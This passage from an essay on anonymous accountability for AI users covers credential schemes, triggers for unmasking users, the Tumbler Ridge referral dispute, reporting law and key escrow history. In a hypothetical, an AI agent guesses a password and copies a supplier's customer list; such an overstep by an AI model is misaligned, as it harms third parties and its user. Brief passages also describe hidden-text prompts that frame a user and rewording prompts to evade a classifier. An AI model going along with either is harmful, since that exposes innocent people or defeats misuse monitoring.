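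The full scheme adds a proof that the sender has locked her real identity, and it prevents the service from framing anyone. It is practical enough for real use, since a signature takes up about 3.5 kilobytes, less than 1% of a typical 400-kilobyte picture, and signing takes tens of milliseconds. The public key has to grow with the list, but the signing time does not.

If the service could put any item on the list, it would have the same power to unmask users as an ordinary opener. Bartusek and colleagues therefore require an outside body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, to authorise the list. Users' devices can check this authorisation without seeing the items. The design could also require several bodies to approve each item. Users still have to trust these bodies, and Wang and colleagues note that a dishonest one could add innocent messages to the list.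 A body could not reasonably publish the items to prove that it hadn't done this, because they would include abuse images.

The item also has to be on the list before anyone sends it. If an image is added on Friday, the service cannot identify someone who sent it the Monday before. Wang and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, because most harmful material is listed only after it has begun to spread. Their own system checks reported messages against the latest list. It reveals the sender only if enough recipients have reported the message, the regulator has listed it, and a separate moderator has read it and agrees. Any one honest participant can prevent abuse, but the platform, the regulator or the moderator can also block a justified trace alone.

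An AI provider could use a list like this for uploads of known abuse images, or perhaps known malware. It would work badly for prompts, which users can reword as easily as they can under message-dependent opening. Image systems handle small changes with perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures the same code, but Bartusek and colleagues warn that attackers may deliberately create different pictures that share a code. An innocent-looking picture could then expose whoever sent it. The list also can't already include something a model has just written for one user, such as a new piece of malware.

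### Bans without names

A provider that only wants to exclude abusive users doesn't need their names. Nymble, a system from the late 2000s, was designed for websites that blocked everyone using the anonymity network Tor because a few of them were vandals. One server sees the user's IP address and issues a pseudonym. A second server, which never sees the address, turns the pseudonym into a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day. The website cannot tell that two tickets belong to the same person.

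If a visitor vandalises a page, the website sends her ticket to the second server and receives a value that lets it recognise her remaining tickets for the day. Her earlier visits stay unlinkable. She can check whether she is on the blocklist before she shows a ticket, so she can avoid showing one that the website would recognise. But the two servers could identify her if they worked together.

Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials, or BLAC, removes that risk. Each user's credential contains a secret number, *x*. At every log-in, her device picks a random value *s* and leaves behind a ticket:

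(*s*, *H*(*s*)ˣ)

The website bans whoever left a ticket by adding the ticket to a public list. Anyone who logs in afterwards has to give a zero-knowledge proof that her own *x* did not produce any ticket on the list. The website learns only that she isn't banned, and the organisation that enrolled her cannot trace her either.

*Revocable Privacy*, a set of seminar slides by Coroş, van der Laan and colleagues, uses Wikipedia to explain why limited-use credentials would not work here. No objective number of edits makes someone a vandal, so a person has to look at the edits and decide. BLAC allows this because the website can ban a ticket for any reason or none. An innocent user who is wrongly banned loses her access but stays anonymous.

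The proof gets longer as the ban list grows. If a device took a millisecond to process each ban, a list as long as Anthropic's for the first half of 2025 would add more than 11 minutes to every log-in.

A more recent system, zk-promises, attaches a hidden callback to each anonymous message, which a moderator can use to ban the author or lower her reputation score without knowing who she is. Before the author can post again, her device must apply any pending penalties and prove that it has. Shroyer's *Wispy* adapts this for group chats on the messaging app Signal. The same approach works for people who abuse a reporting system. In Troll Patrol, as Lantern (2026) summarises it, users who file too many false reports about internet censorship lose the ability to report, and nobody learns their identity.

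Bans can still weaken anonymity in a small group. Shroyer notes that a malicious moderator could ban honest members one after another, leaving fewer people who could have written the next message. This would hardly matter on a service with a million users, but it might in a programme that gave 40 biologists access to a less restricted model. Shroyer also says that Wispy isn't meant to protect against recognition by writing style, and AI prompts contain much more text than most group chats.

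Anyone who can enrol twice can evade an anonymous ban. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around OpenAI's ban with a second account. If each person could obtain only one credential, a BLAC-style ban would have prevented that without OpenAI needing to know whose credential it was. But somebody would have had to check identities at enrolment to enforce the limit, and the police would have learned nothing from the ban.

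### Anonymous credits for AI services

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Crapis and Buterin, combines both approaches, with AI services as its main example. They posted it on a research forum for Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin co-founded. A user makes a single deposit, for example 100 USDC (about $100 in a digital currency), into a smart contract, a blockchain program that can hold funds. She can then send 500 queries to a language model. Crapis and Buterin claim that the provider is sure of being paid but cannot link the queries to her or to each other.

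Each query uses up a numbered ticket. Her device proves that she has enough credit by showing that

(*i* + 1) × *C*ₘₐₓ ≤ *D* + *R*

where *i* is the ticket's number, counting from zero, *C*ₘₐₓ is the most that one query can cost, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total of her refunds for queries that cost less. The proof reveals neither *i* nor *R*.

The device also sends a point on the line *y* = *k* + *ax*, where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* is fixed by the ticket and *x* is a hash of the prompt. A single point reveals nothing about *k*. If she uses one ticket for two different prompts, the provider has two points and can work out the line, and therefore *k*. Whoever finds *k* can take her deposit. The key doesn't reveal her name, but as someone pointed out in a reply on the forum, the deposit is a public transaction, and the exchange where she bought the currency may have checked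 her identity.

A second deposit, called the policy stake, covers misuse. If a prompt breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon, the provider can have this stake destroyed. The provider cannot keep the money, so it has no direct financial reason to make false accusations. The blockchain records the event alongside a code for the ticket, and the user stays anonymous. Crapis and Buterin say the public could then check how often a provider destroys stakes and what evidence it posts.

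The public check is weaker than it sounds, because posting evidence is optional. An outsider could learn almost nothing from a hash of the prompt, while the full prompt might reveal who wrote it. The post also does not explain how the contract would identify whose stake to destroy, since the ticket's code deliberately does not point to any deposit. The system could require users to prove that none of the penalised tickets was theirs, as in BLAC, but Crapis and Buterin's proof does not include this step.

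Other replies questioned whether the queries would be unlinkable. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face argued that a provider could group them by response time and length. He also simulated an alternative version, in which the server updates an encrypted total of each user's refunds, and was able to link all of each user's requests. Crapis then specified an extra step to disguise the total. Developers have built a demonstration of much of the proposal, but without the rate limits or the forfeiture of deposits.

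Even if all of this worked, the penalty would deter some people much more than others. Losing $100 might stop a bored teenager, but a state-sponsored espionage group would easily absorb the loss. A stake large enough to worry the group would be more than most ordinary users could afford.

### What a machine can check

A fixed rule can replace a human opener only if a machine can detect when someone has broken it. A machine can easily detect a coin spent twice, a 201st prompt when the daily limit is 200, or an exact copy of a listed file. If a person has to review the evidence first, that person has much the same power as an opener, as the authority does in Blazy and Mallordy's protocol.

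Whether a request to an AI is serious misuse usually depends on its meaning and the user's intent. The requests in the 2025 espionage campaign, for instance, looked like those of real security firms. Known abuse images and attacks that rely on sheer repetition are exceptions, but in most of the cases that worry providers, no simple test of the text can distinguish guilty users from innocent ones. Automatic unmasking therefore suits rate limits and known material much better than cases that require judgement. This limitation does not apply to anonymous bans, which can enforce a human decision as easily as an automatic one.

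The obvious reply is to base the rule on a classifier's output. A provider could announce, for instance, that a user's identity becomes recoverable after prompts on three separate days score above 0.99 for weapons work. A machine can check that. Bartusek and colleagues' definition covers general functions as well as lists, although every scheme they built handles only lists. Proving cryptographically that a large classifier gave a particular score is still slow, but a trusted execution environment might verify the score with less computation.

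The classifier's mistakes are a harder problem. Because nearly all users are honest, most of the names revealed could belong to honest users even if false alarms are rare. In a system with human review, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and exposes one conversation. Under an automatic rule, it reveals the user's identity, and nobody can make that secret again. A provider can lift a mistaken ban or compensate someone for a lost deposit, so it can reasonably accept more errors in penalties that leave anonymity in place.

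The mistakes would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A toxicologist or a crime novelist might trigger the classifier every working day, so requiring three flags instead of one would protect them very little. An enemy could also cause a mistake on purpose. To expose Marta, the vet, they could send her a document with hidden text about nerve agents and wait for her to paste it into the chatbot. Her device would sign the prompt, the classifier would flag it, and the rule would unmask her.

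Fixing the classifier in advance also forces the provider to choose between publishing it and keeping it secret. If the provider publishes it, users can see what would unmask them, but an attacker can run it privately and reword a request until it scores below the threshold for unmasking. If the provider keeps it secret, users cannot tell what the rule is and have to trust the provider not to train the classifier to flag journalists.

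## What evidence should trigger unmasking

Software cannot reliably tell a user who is planning an attack from one who is writing a novel about an attack, so people usually have to decide whom to unmask. They need a trigger, which is a condition the evidence must meet before they unmask anyone.

A provider may name a user because its staff judge that somebody is about to get hurt. It may also do so because of a pattern of activity, such as weeks of probing other people's computers, even if no single request was alarming. It may have a legal duty to report certain material, whether or not it thinks anyone is in danger. A court may also order it to hand over a name, largely regardless of its own opinion of the user.

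| Trigger | Who decides | What the decision rests on | Figures from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | The provider's staff | A prediction of what the user will do | More than 200 police referrals, July–September 2026 |
| Pattern of activity | The provider's staff, after software has linked the requests | What the user has done over time | None published |
| Reporting duty | The legislature, in advance | Whether the material belongs to a listed category | 126,597 child safety reports, January–June 2026 |
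| Court order or other legal process | A judge or, for many subpoenas, a prosecutor | Whether investigators have met the legal standard | 620 non-content and 146 content requests, January–June 2026 |

The reporting duty produces by far the most reports. OpenAI files about 700 a day, based on the total on its *Trust & transparency* page. Some concern the same person, since OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image. The reports may include information about the user, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passes them to the police. According to Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026), one such report, from xAI, led to an arrest in Florida.

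OpenAI does not always grant government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Ten requests are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that OpenAI does not hand over data just because an official says the matter is urgent.

### Review, bans and referrals

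Providers need separate thresholds for reading a user's conversation, banning the user and naming them to the police. OpenAI assesses the risk against structured criteria before referring a user. It is also adding milder steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

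Reviewers decide on a ban by comparing what the user did with the provider's rules, whereas to decide on a referral to the police they have to predict what somebody will do next. A man who uses a chatbot to write spam may deserve a ban without being a danger to anyone. A woman who writes that her brother has bought a rifle and keeps talking about his old school has broken no rule, but the police may need to hear from her provider immediately.

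How sure a provider should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, *B* the harm that a referral would prevent if so, and *C* the harm it would do to an innocent user. A referral does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 100 times *C*, the provider should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking, even though 99 of every 100 people at that level of risk are innocent. If the police could stop only a quarter of the attacks they heard about, *B* would be a quarter as large and the threshold would rise to about 4%.

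Many people would find either figure uncomfortably low, perhaps partly because *C* is easy to underestimate. It includes the questions that other users stop asking once they hear about the police visit. *C* is usually much smaller for a reversible penalty such as a ban.

### Why most flags point to innocent people

Suppose that a service has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are serious misusers. Its software flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 900 misusers and about one million innocent people. The probability that a flagged user is a misuser is

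900 / (900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about 1 in 1,100. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need about 83,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for 45 people.

If a second, independent check with the same error rates examined everyone the first one flagged, 810 misusers and about 1,000 innocent people would remain, so a flagged user would have a 45% chance of being a misuser. A third independent check would leave 729 misusers and one innocent person. In theory, a provider could combine a few ordinary checks and be nearly certain that the people it named were misusers.

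In practice, checks are rarely independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to react to the same words. A human reviewer may understand the text better, but she reads the same conversation, lacks the same context, and knows that the software has already flagged it as suspicious.

Suppose 100,000 of the million innocent people are crime writers, toxicologists and others whose ordinary work sets off every check. The second check clears nearly all of the other 900,000, but about 100,900 innocent people remain. A third check would still leave just over 100,000. The number remaining rises quickly as this group grows.

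| Innocent users who set off both checks every time | False flags after two checks | Chance that a flagged user is a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | About 11,000 | 7% |
| 100,000 | About 101,000 | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | About 500,000 | 0.2% |

Better evidence usually has to come from outside the conversation, such as a record of a gun purchase or a company's confirmation that someone has broken into its network. The police can obtain much of this evidence, but often only if they know whom to look up. This is a reason to refer some cases before the provider is sure, although doing so means that innocent people will lose their anonymity so that the police can clear them.

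### OpenAI's decision before Tumbler Ridge

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but, according to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its test for a referral. The attacker went on to kill eight people in February 2026.

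Who reached that conclusion is now in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, had been involved. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators applied the trigger correctly and changing its wording would not have helped.

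OpenAI told a newspaper that referring users to the police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now recognise that someone may be about to commit violence even if they haven't discussed the target, the means or the timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary told the Canadian government that under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in 2025.

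She wrote this about two weeks after the shooting, and said the work with experts had begun several months earlier. If the new criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI could have caught this case by applying them to accounts it had previously banned for violence. A provider that loosens a trigger therefore has to decide whether to reopen old cases. Reopening them would protect more people but would also unmask users it had previously cleared.

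The original decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who hurt nobody. If there were 500, a rule that caught this attacker would also have sent police to 500 other homes.

### What happened to other users

For a service with a billion users, 200 referrals a quarter would be one for every five million people. That low rate does not show whether OpenAI is choosing the right cases to refer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no number for bans or automatically ended chats, so outsiders cannot work out how often a ban leads to a referral. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Testing that claim would require knowing how many referrals the police found justified and how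 many attackers OpenAI missed. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and may provide some of this information.

After a referral from OpenAI, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Rijo recounts that the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the man's questions but not ChatGPT's replies. In Strasbourg, police arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions. The FBI had alerted the French, but it is unclear how it came to see the exchange.

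Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from press accounts of police records. In one, a user told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He sent the message on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Common Dreams dates the call to the previous year and reports that Anthropic did not give transcripts to the police.

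About six weeks after the August threat, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and later wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and Anthropic alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

Both users had named a target and a weapon, so either case would probably have met even OpenAI's older, stricter criteria. Anthropic could reasonably call the police. But Brinsa found no published account of who at Anthropic makes these decisions, how quickly, or what threshold they use. The four days in San Francisco are hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless Anthropic's staff did not see the message until Tuesday.

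Police who receive a name and a company's conclusion without the transcript cannot judge for themselves whether the user was joking. Content-blind systems could make this problem common, because a provider's staff who see only a category and a severity have very little evidence to show that harm is imminent and can give the police only an alert.

### What American and European law requires

Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a company may, but need not, disclose a user's communications if it believes in good faith that someone faces an immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. De Mello Barreto (2025) concludes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that AI providers can therefore legally warn the authorities but have no clear obligation to do so. An attack that only stole data would not normally count as an emergency under the Act.

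The reporting duty for child sexual abuse material is stricter. A provider that becomes aware of such material must report it to the national centre but has no duty to search for it. Under the statute, the provider still decides whether to include the user's identity in the report.

American law protects users' names less than their conversations, which makes sense if a name is an ordinary billing detail. But on a pseudonymous service, the name is what users most want to protect, and the police could get it by subpoena with weaker evidence than they would need to read a prompt.

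Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates a broader duty. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. Suspicion is enough, and the crime may be past, present or likely, so the harm need not be imminent. The article covers services that store information at users' request, so a chatbot that saves conversations might well qualify, while an API that retains nothing probably would not. The duty does not require a provider to collect names it doesn't have.

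### How courts unmask anonymous speakers

American courts have developed a more demanding standard for private lawsuits. Someone who wants to sue an anonymous critic for defamation usually has to ask a court to make a website or internet provider reveal the critic's name. If courts granted every such request, a company could expose its critics by filing a weak claim and then dropping it.

In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted to identify people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that a plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a reply, identify the exact statements at issue, state a valid legal claim, and produce evidence for each element of that claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity. Dendrite lost because it had not shown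 that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test after a town councillor, Cahill, sued over insulting posts on a local blog. The court kept the requirement to notify the speaker but dropped the separate balancing step. It also required enough evidence for the claim to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out cases that no reasonable jury could accept. Cahill could not unmask his critic because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts as statements of fact.

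Neither test binds an AI company that chooses to call the police, or police who have a warrant. Both tests also concern public speech that has already caused harm, whereas a prompt is private and the harm may still be preventable. Notifying a suspected bomber before revealing his name would defeat the purpose of unmasking him. Still, the evidence requirements transfer quite well to AI monitoring. A reviewer who had to point to the exact words, say which crime they suggested and give evidence for each part of it would find it harder to refer someone because of general unease.

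### Should reporting be compulsory?

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A reporting duty would reduce commercial pressure on the decision to report. It could also make thresholds consistent, so that a user's chance of being unmasked would not depend on which chatbot they used.

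De Mello Barreto adds that a banned user can move to another model, so developers need some central system to warn each other. Such a system threatens users' pseudonymity, because a warning is of little use to another company unless it identifies the person across services, and the obvious identifier is a name.

Banking offers a precedent. Since 1970 American banks have had to keep records of customers' identities and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1974, partly because they covered specific categories of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process. But American financial firms now file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, because they risk a penalty for failing to report and almost none for reporting too much. An AI company under a similar law would have a strong incentive to refer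 users even when the probability of misuse was much too low to justify the harm to them.

A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for misuse. If a company must report only the misuse it finds, it can have less to report by monitoring less, or by moving to models that run on users' own devices.

A law requiring AI companies to scan every conversation would raise a constitutional problem because it might turn them into agents of the state. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, and courts have accepted the child abuse reporting law largely because it does not require providers to search. The Supreme Court's older cases gave little protection to information people had shared with a company, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history. It considered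 how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto thinks conversations with AI raise concerns on all three counts, though the last is the weakest because users still choose what to type.

He suggests that a monitoring law could limit scanning to defined signs of catastrophic misuse, require companies to delete the data after a set period, and bar police from using it to pursue other offences. Geist would rather require companies to be more transparent than require them to report more users to the police.

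The case for a duty to call the police seems strongest when a provider's own reviewers have already concluded that someone's life is in danger. The duty would then require no further searching and would only prevent the company from keeping quiet. Whether it would have helped at Tumbler Ridge depends on disputed facts. By the plaintiffs' account, OpenAI would have had to call the police, but OpenAI says its reviewers never concluded that a life was in danger, in which case the duty would not have applied.

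### A novelist, a security researcher and an agent's owner

Under OpenAI's older criteria, a reviewer could fairly easily clear a novelist writing about a school shooting, because her manuscript contains no real target or date. Under the looser criteria, the absence of those details no longer rules out a referral. A reviewer also cannot dismiss everything that looks like fiction, because the Tumbler Ridge attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence too. Characters who develop over many chapters would be good evidence in the novelist's favour, but questions about the floor plan of her nearest school would not.

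She would fare worse under a trigger based on patterns, because she would set it off every week for a year. The child abuse reporting duty would not normally affect her, since it mainly concerns images. A court order could unmask her by accident if it was a reverse warrant and she had researched the same poison as a real murderer.

A security researcher threatens nobody, so a trigger that requires danger to life should not flag him. But a trigger based on patterns of cyberattack activity often would, and reading more of his prompts would not show whether he had permission from the owner of the target system. That permission is what distinguishes him from an intruder, and only someone outside the conversation can confirm it. Until a victim comes forward or the provider finds stolen data, the evidence might justify a warning or a temporary block, but hardly a referral by name.

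Even a confirmed victim is not always enough to justify unmasking a user. Suppose Marta, the vet, asks an AI agent to collect drug prices from suppliers' websites. One supplier keeps its prices behind a log-in page, so the agent guesses a password, gets in and copies the customer list. The supplier confirms the break-in, and the requests came from Marta's account. If the monitoring software reported only a category and a severity, it would produce the same alert for Marta as for someone who had told the agent to steal the list.

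Her instructions and the agent's record of its actions would show the difference, as would evidence of whether she saw the break-in and let it continue. A court using the *Dendrite* test would want evidence for every element of the claim, including her intent if the claim depended on it. *Cahill* is less helpful because the court did not require the councillor to prove the speaker's state of mind before he knew who the speaker was. The reason for that exception is much weaker with an AI agent, since a reviewer can read the user's instructions without knowing the user's name.

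## Why key escrow failed and how far the lesson applies

A trigger for unmasking is useful only if somebody can recover the user's name when the evidence meets it. In the 1990s the US government sought a similar power over encrypted content. It promoted key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key so that authorities can read what was encrypted. The government eventually dropped the plan, and many security experts treat the episode as a warning against built-in access of any kind. Identity escrow, which covers names instead of messages, has some of the same weaknesses and avoids others.

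### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Manufacturers would build it into telephones to protect calls from ordinary eavesdroppers but still let the police listen in. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a 2011 retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes Clipper as a tamper-resistant replacement for chips that used DES, the standard cipher of the time. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key. DES keys have 56 bits, so an attacker trying every possible key would have about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many to try with Skipjack.

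Each chip had a permanent key, and the government kept a copy of it in two halves. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result with the call, along with its serial number. Police who had recorded the call and obtained a court order could use the serial number to request both halves of the permanent key. They could then decrypt the temporary key and use it to decrypt the conversation.

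The Commerce Department's standards institute was to hold one half of each chip's key and the Treasury Department the other, according to *Cyphernomicon*, a 1990s compendium on cryptography. IT History Journal's *Directive to launch the Clipper Chip project* explains that neither agency could decrypt anything alone. Once both agencies had released their halves, investigators could decrypt any call they had recorded from that chip. Only the system's rules, not its mathematics, would limit investigators to the calls that the court order covered.

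The administration's fears of terrorism helped the plan, particularly after the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993. The FBI, the NSA and Vice President Al Gore supported it. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote a classified 1992 FBI report that went further, recommending a ban on encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. Clipper's opponents included Microsoft, the cryptography company RSADSI, digital rights groups and many academic cryptographers.

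To encourage manufacturers to adopt Clipper, the government let them freely export products that contained it. American law otherwise restricted exports of strong encryption, and companies that did not want to make two versions of a product often sold the weaker one at home as well.

The chip was defunct by 1996, according to the digital rights group EFF, but the administration kept pursuing key escrow. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys, and renamed the idea "key recovery". That October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years, instead of the usual 40-bit, if they committed to building key recovery into later products. They would have to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and more than 50 eventually joined. It is unclear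 how many meant to deliver it. RSADSI's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, belonged to the alliance but attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* in September 1997.

### Why the government gave up

The technical objections were serious. In 1994 Blaze found a design flaw in Clipper's escrow feature. Three years later, a group of prominent cryptographers argued in a report that nobody knew how to run escrow securely on the scale the government wanted. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the digital rights group that organised the report, recalls that the report stopped the government from claiming that it knew what it was doing and should be trusted.

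But Jarvis and Martin conclude that such arguments had at most a minor effect on the decision to drop the policy. Blaze published his finding in 1994, and the government was still promoting escrow in 1997. They also discount the effect of Pretty Good Privacy, a free, downloadable encryption program, because in the 1990s it was too hard for most people to use.

They give most weight to a commercial cause. American software companies expected foreign customers to refuse products whose keys the US government could obtain. Those customers could buy elsewhere, since a trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, against 133 American ones. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" in the outcome.

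The companies' prediction may have been too pessimistic. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, said that nobody had examined it closely. A company selling phones in Turkey, for example, could have left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. Nobody in industry wanted to try this, and companies were not going to rely on the NSA's view of the market.

Politics made the commercial problem worse. France supported the American proposals, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. In the United States, Congress passed neither the bills to promote escrow nor those to loosen export controls. Courts disagreed on whether the export controls violated freedom of speech. Richard George, a former technical director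 at the NSA, thinks these cases and the public's anger about privacy mattered most, though he was the only one of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees to dismiss the influence of industry.

Jarvis and Martin interviewed just 11 people, more than 20 years after the events, and some of them had reputations to defend. Still, McConnell was well placed to know, and several others agreed with him. If the commercial explanation is right, Clipper's failure is weak evidence about whether escrow would have been secure, because no one ever ran it on a large scale. It is better evidence that customers avoid a product with a government key when they can buy one without it.

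### The experts' case against escrow

The security argument therefore has to be judged on its own premises, which two papers set out. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what any escrow system would need to meet the government's requirements. When the FBI and the British prime minister again called for access to encrypted data, most of the same people wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). It argued that the damage from such access would now be even greater, because society depended far more on encryption.

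Both papers start from the danger of a stored key. A thief who steals an escrow agent's key may be able to read everybody's messages, rather than just those of one user, and a dishonest employee of the agent could do the same. Splitting the key reduces the risk, but the systems needed to combine the parts are also open to attack. The government also demanded an answer within two hours, day or night, so an agent could hardly keep the key in a vault disconnected from any network, as an engineer would normally want to.

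The system would also be too complex to secure. The 1997 report counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and expected hundreds of billions of temporary keys. For each request, an agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then send the right data to the right place. Anyone who stole an officer's digital signature key could forge requests for other people's keys. Even the NSA, perhaps the most skilled cryptographic organisation in the world, had designed a flawed escrow system.

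If the US government could demand keys, so could the British and Chinese governments, and a company would have to decide whose court orders to obey. Abelson and colleagues doubted that German or French organisations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data. They also asked whether China and the United States could ever accept the same escrow agent.

Key escrow helps the police only if nearly everyone uses it, but determined offenders could avoid it, for example by installing software from a country that does not require it. Ordinary users would be left with the extra risk.

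Finally, escrow undoes protections that limit the damage from theft. With forward secrecy, two devices create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of reading those messages. Many systems also use a single key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them.

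The 1998 edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, reported that after a year nobody had substantively challenged the main finding, which was about risk and cost. A risky system could still be worth having if it prevented enough serious crime, and neither paper estimates how much it would prevent.

### Breaches of lawful-access systems

The best evidence for the experts' fears comes from telephone networks, where the law has often required companies to build in a means of wiretapping. Vodafone Greece bought a telephone switch from Ericsson, and a software upgrade in 2003 added wiretapping features. Vodafone had not ordered these features, so it lacked the tools to audit their use. Somebody turned the features on and tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and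 2005. The company found out only because some text messages failed to arrive. Ten years later, Abelson and colleagues wrote that the culprits were still unknown.

Between 1996 and 2006, Telecom Italia's own employees seem to have enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and politicians, apparently for money. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with American wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

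In a much larger case, American officials discovered in 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several US telephone companies. In November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

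Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence than the Greek case that hackers will exploit access built for the police, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The hackers seem to have relied mainly on known flaws in network equipment and reached the surveillance material once they were inside. Phone companies also keep call records for their own purposes, so wiretapping laws did not create that target. But the theft is relevant to identity escrow because a foreign government thought call records worth stealing even though they show only who spoke to whom, not what they said.

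### What defenders of access argued

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, was one of Clipper's most prominent academic supporters. She argued that courts had long been able to authorise wiretaps and that unbreakable encryption would remove this power without any democratic decision. She thought that requiring a court order and the involvement of two separate agencies would keep abuse rare. She also served on an outside panel that reviewed Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, in 1993 and found no significant weakness.

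She later became less sure that escrow was needed, and told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI had not been having much trouble with encryption after all. In 1992 the FBI had predicted that within three years it would be able to understand no more than 40% of its wiretaps, but that did not happen. Baker replies that the warnings were right but early, and that terrorists and other criminals now do use encryption nobody can break.

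Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, tried to answer the technical objections in 2018. Under his proposal, a phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key. Police who had seized the phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a secure vault. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it, so investigators could not plant evidence on it afterwards and the owner could tell that somebody had opened it.

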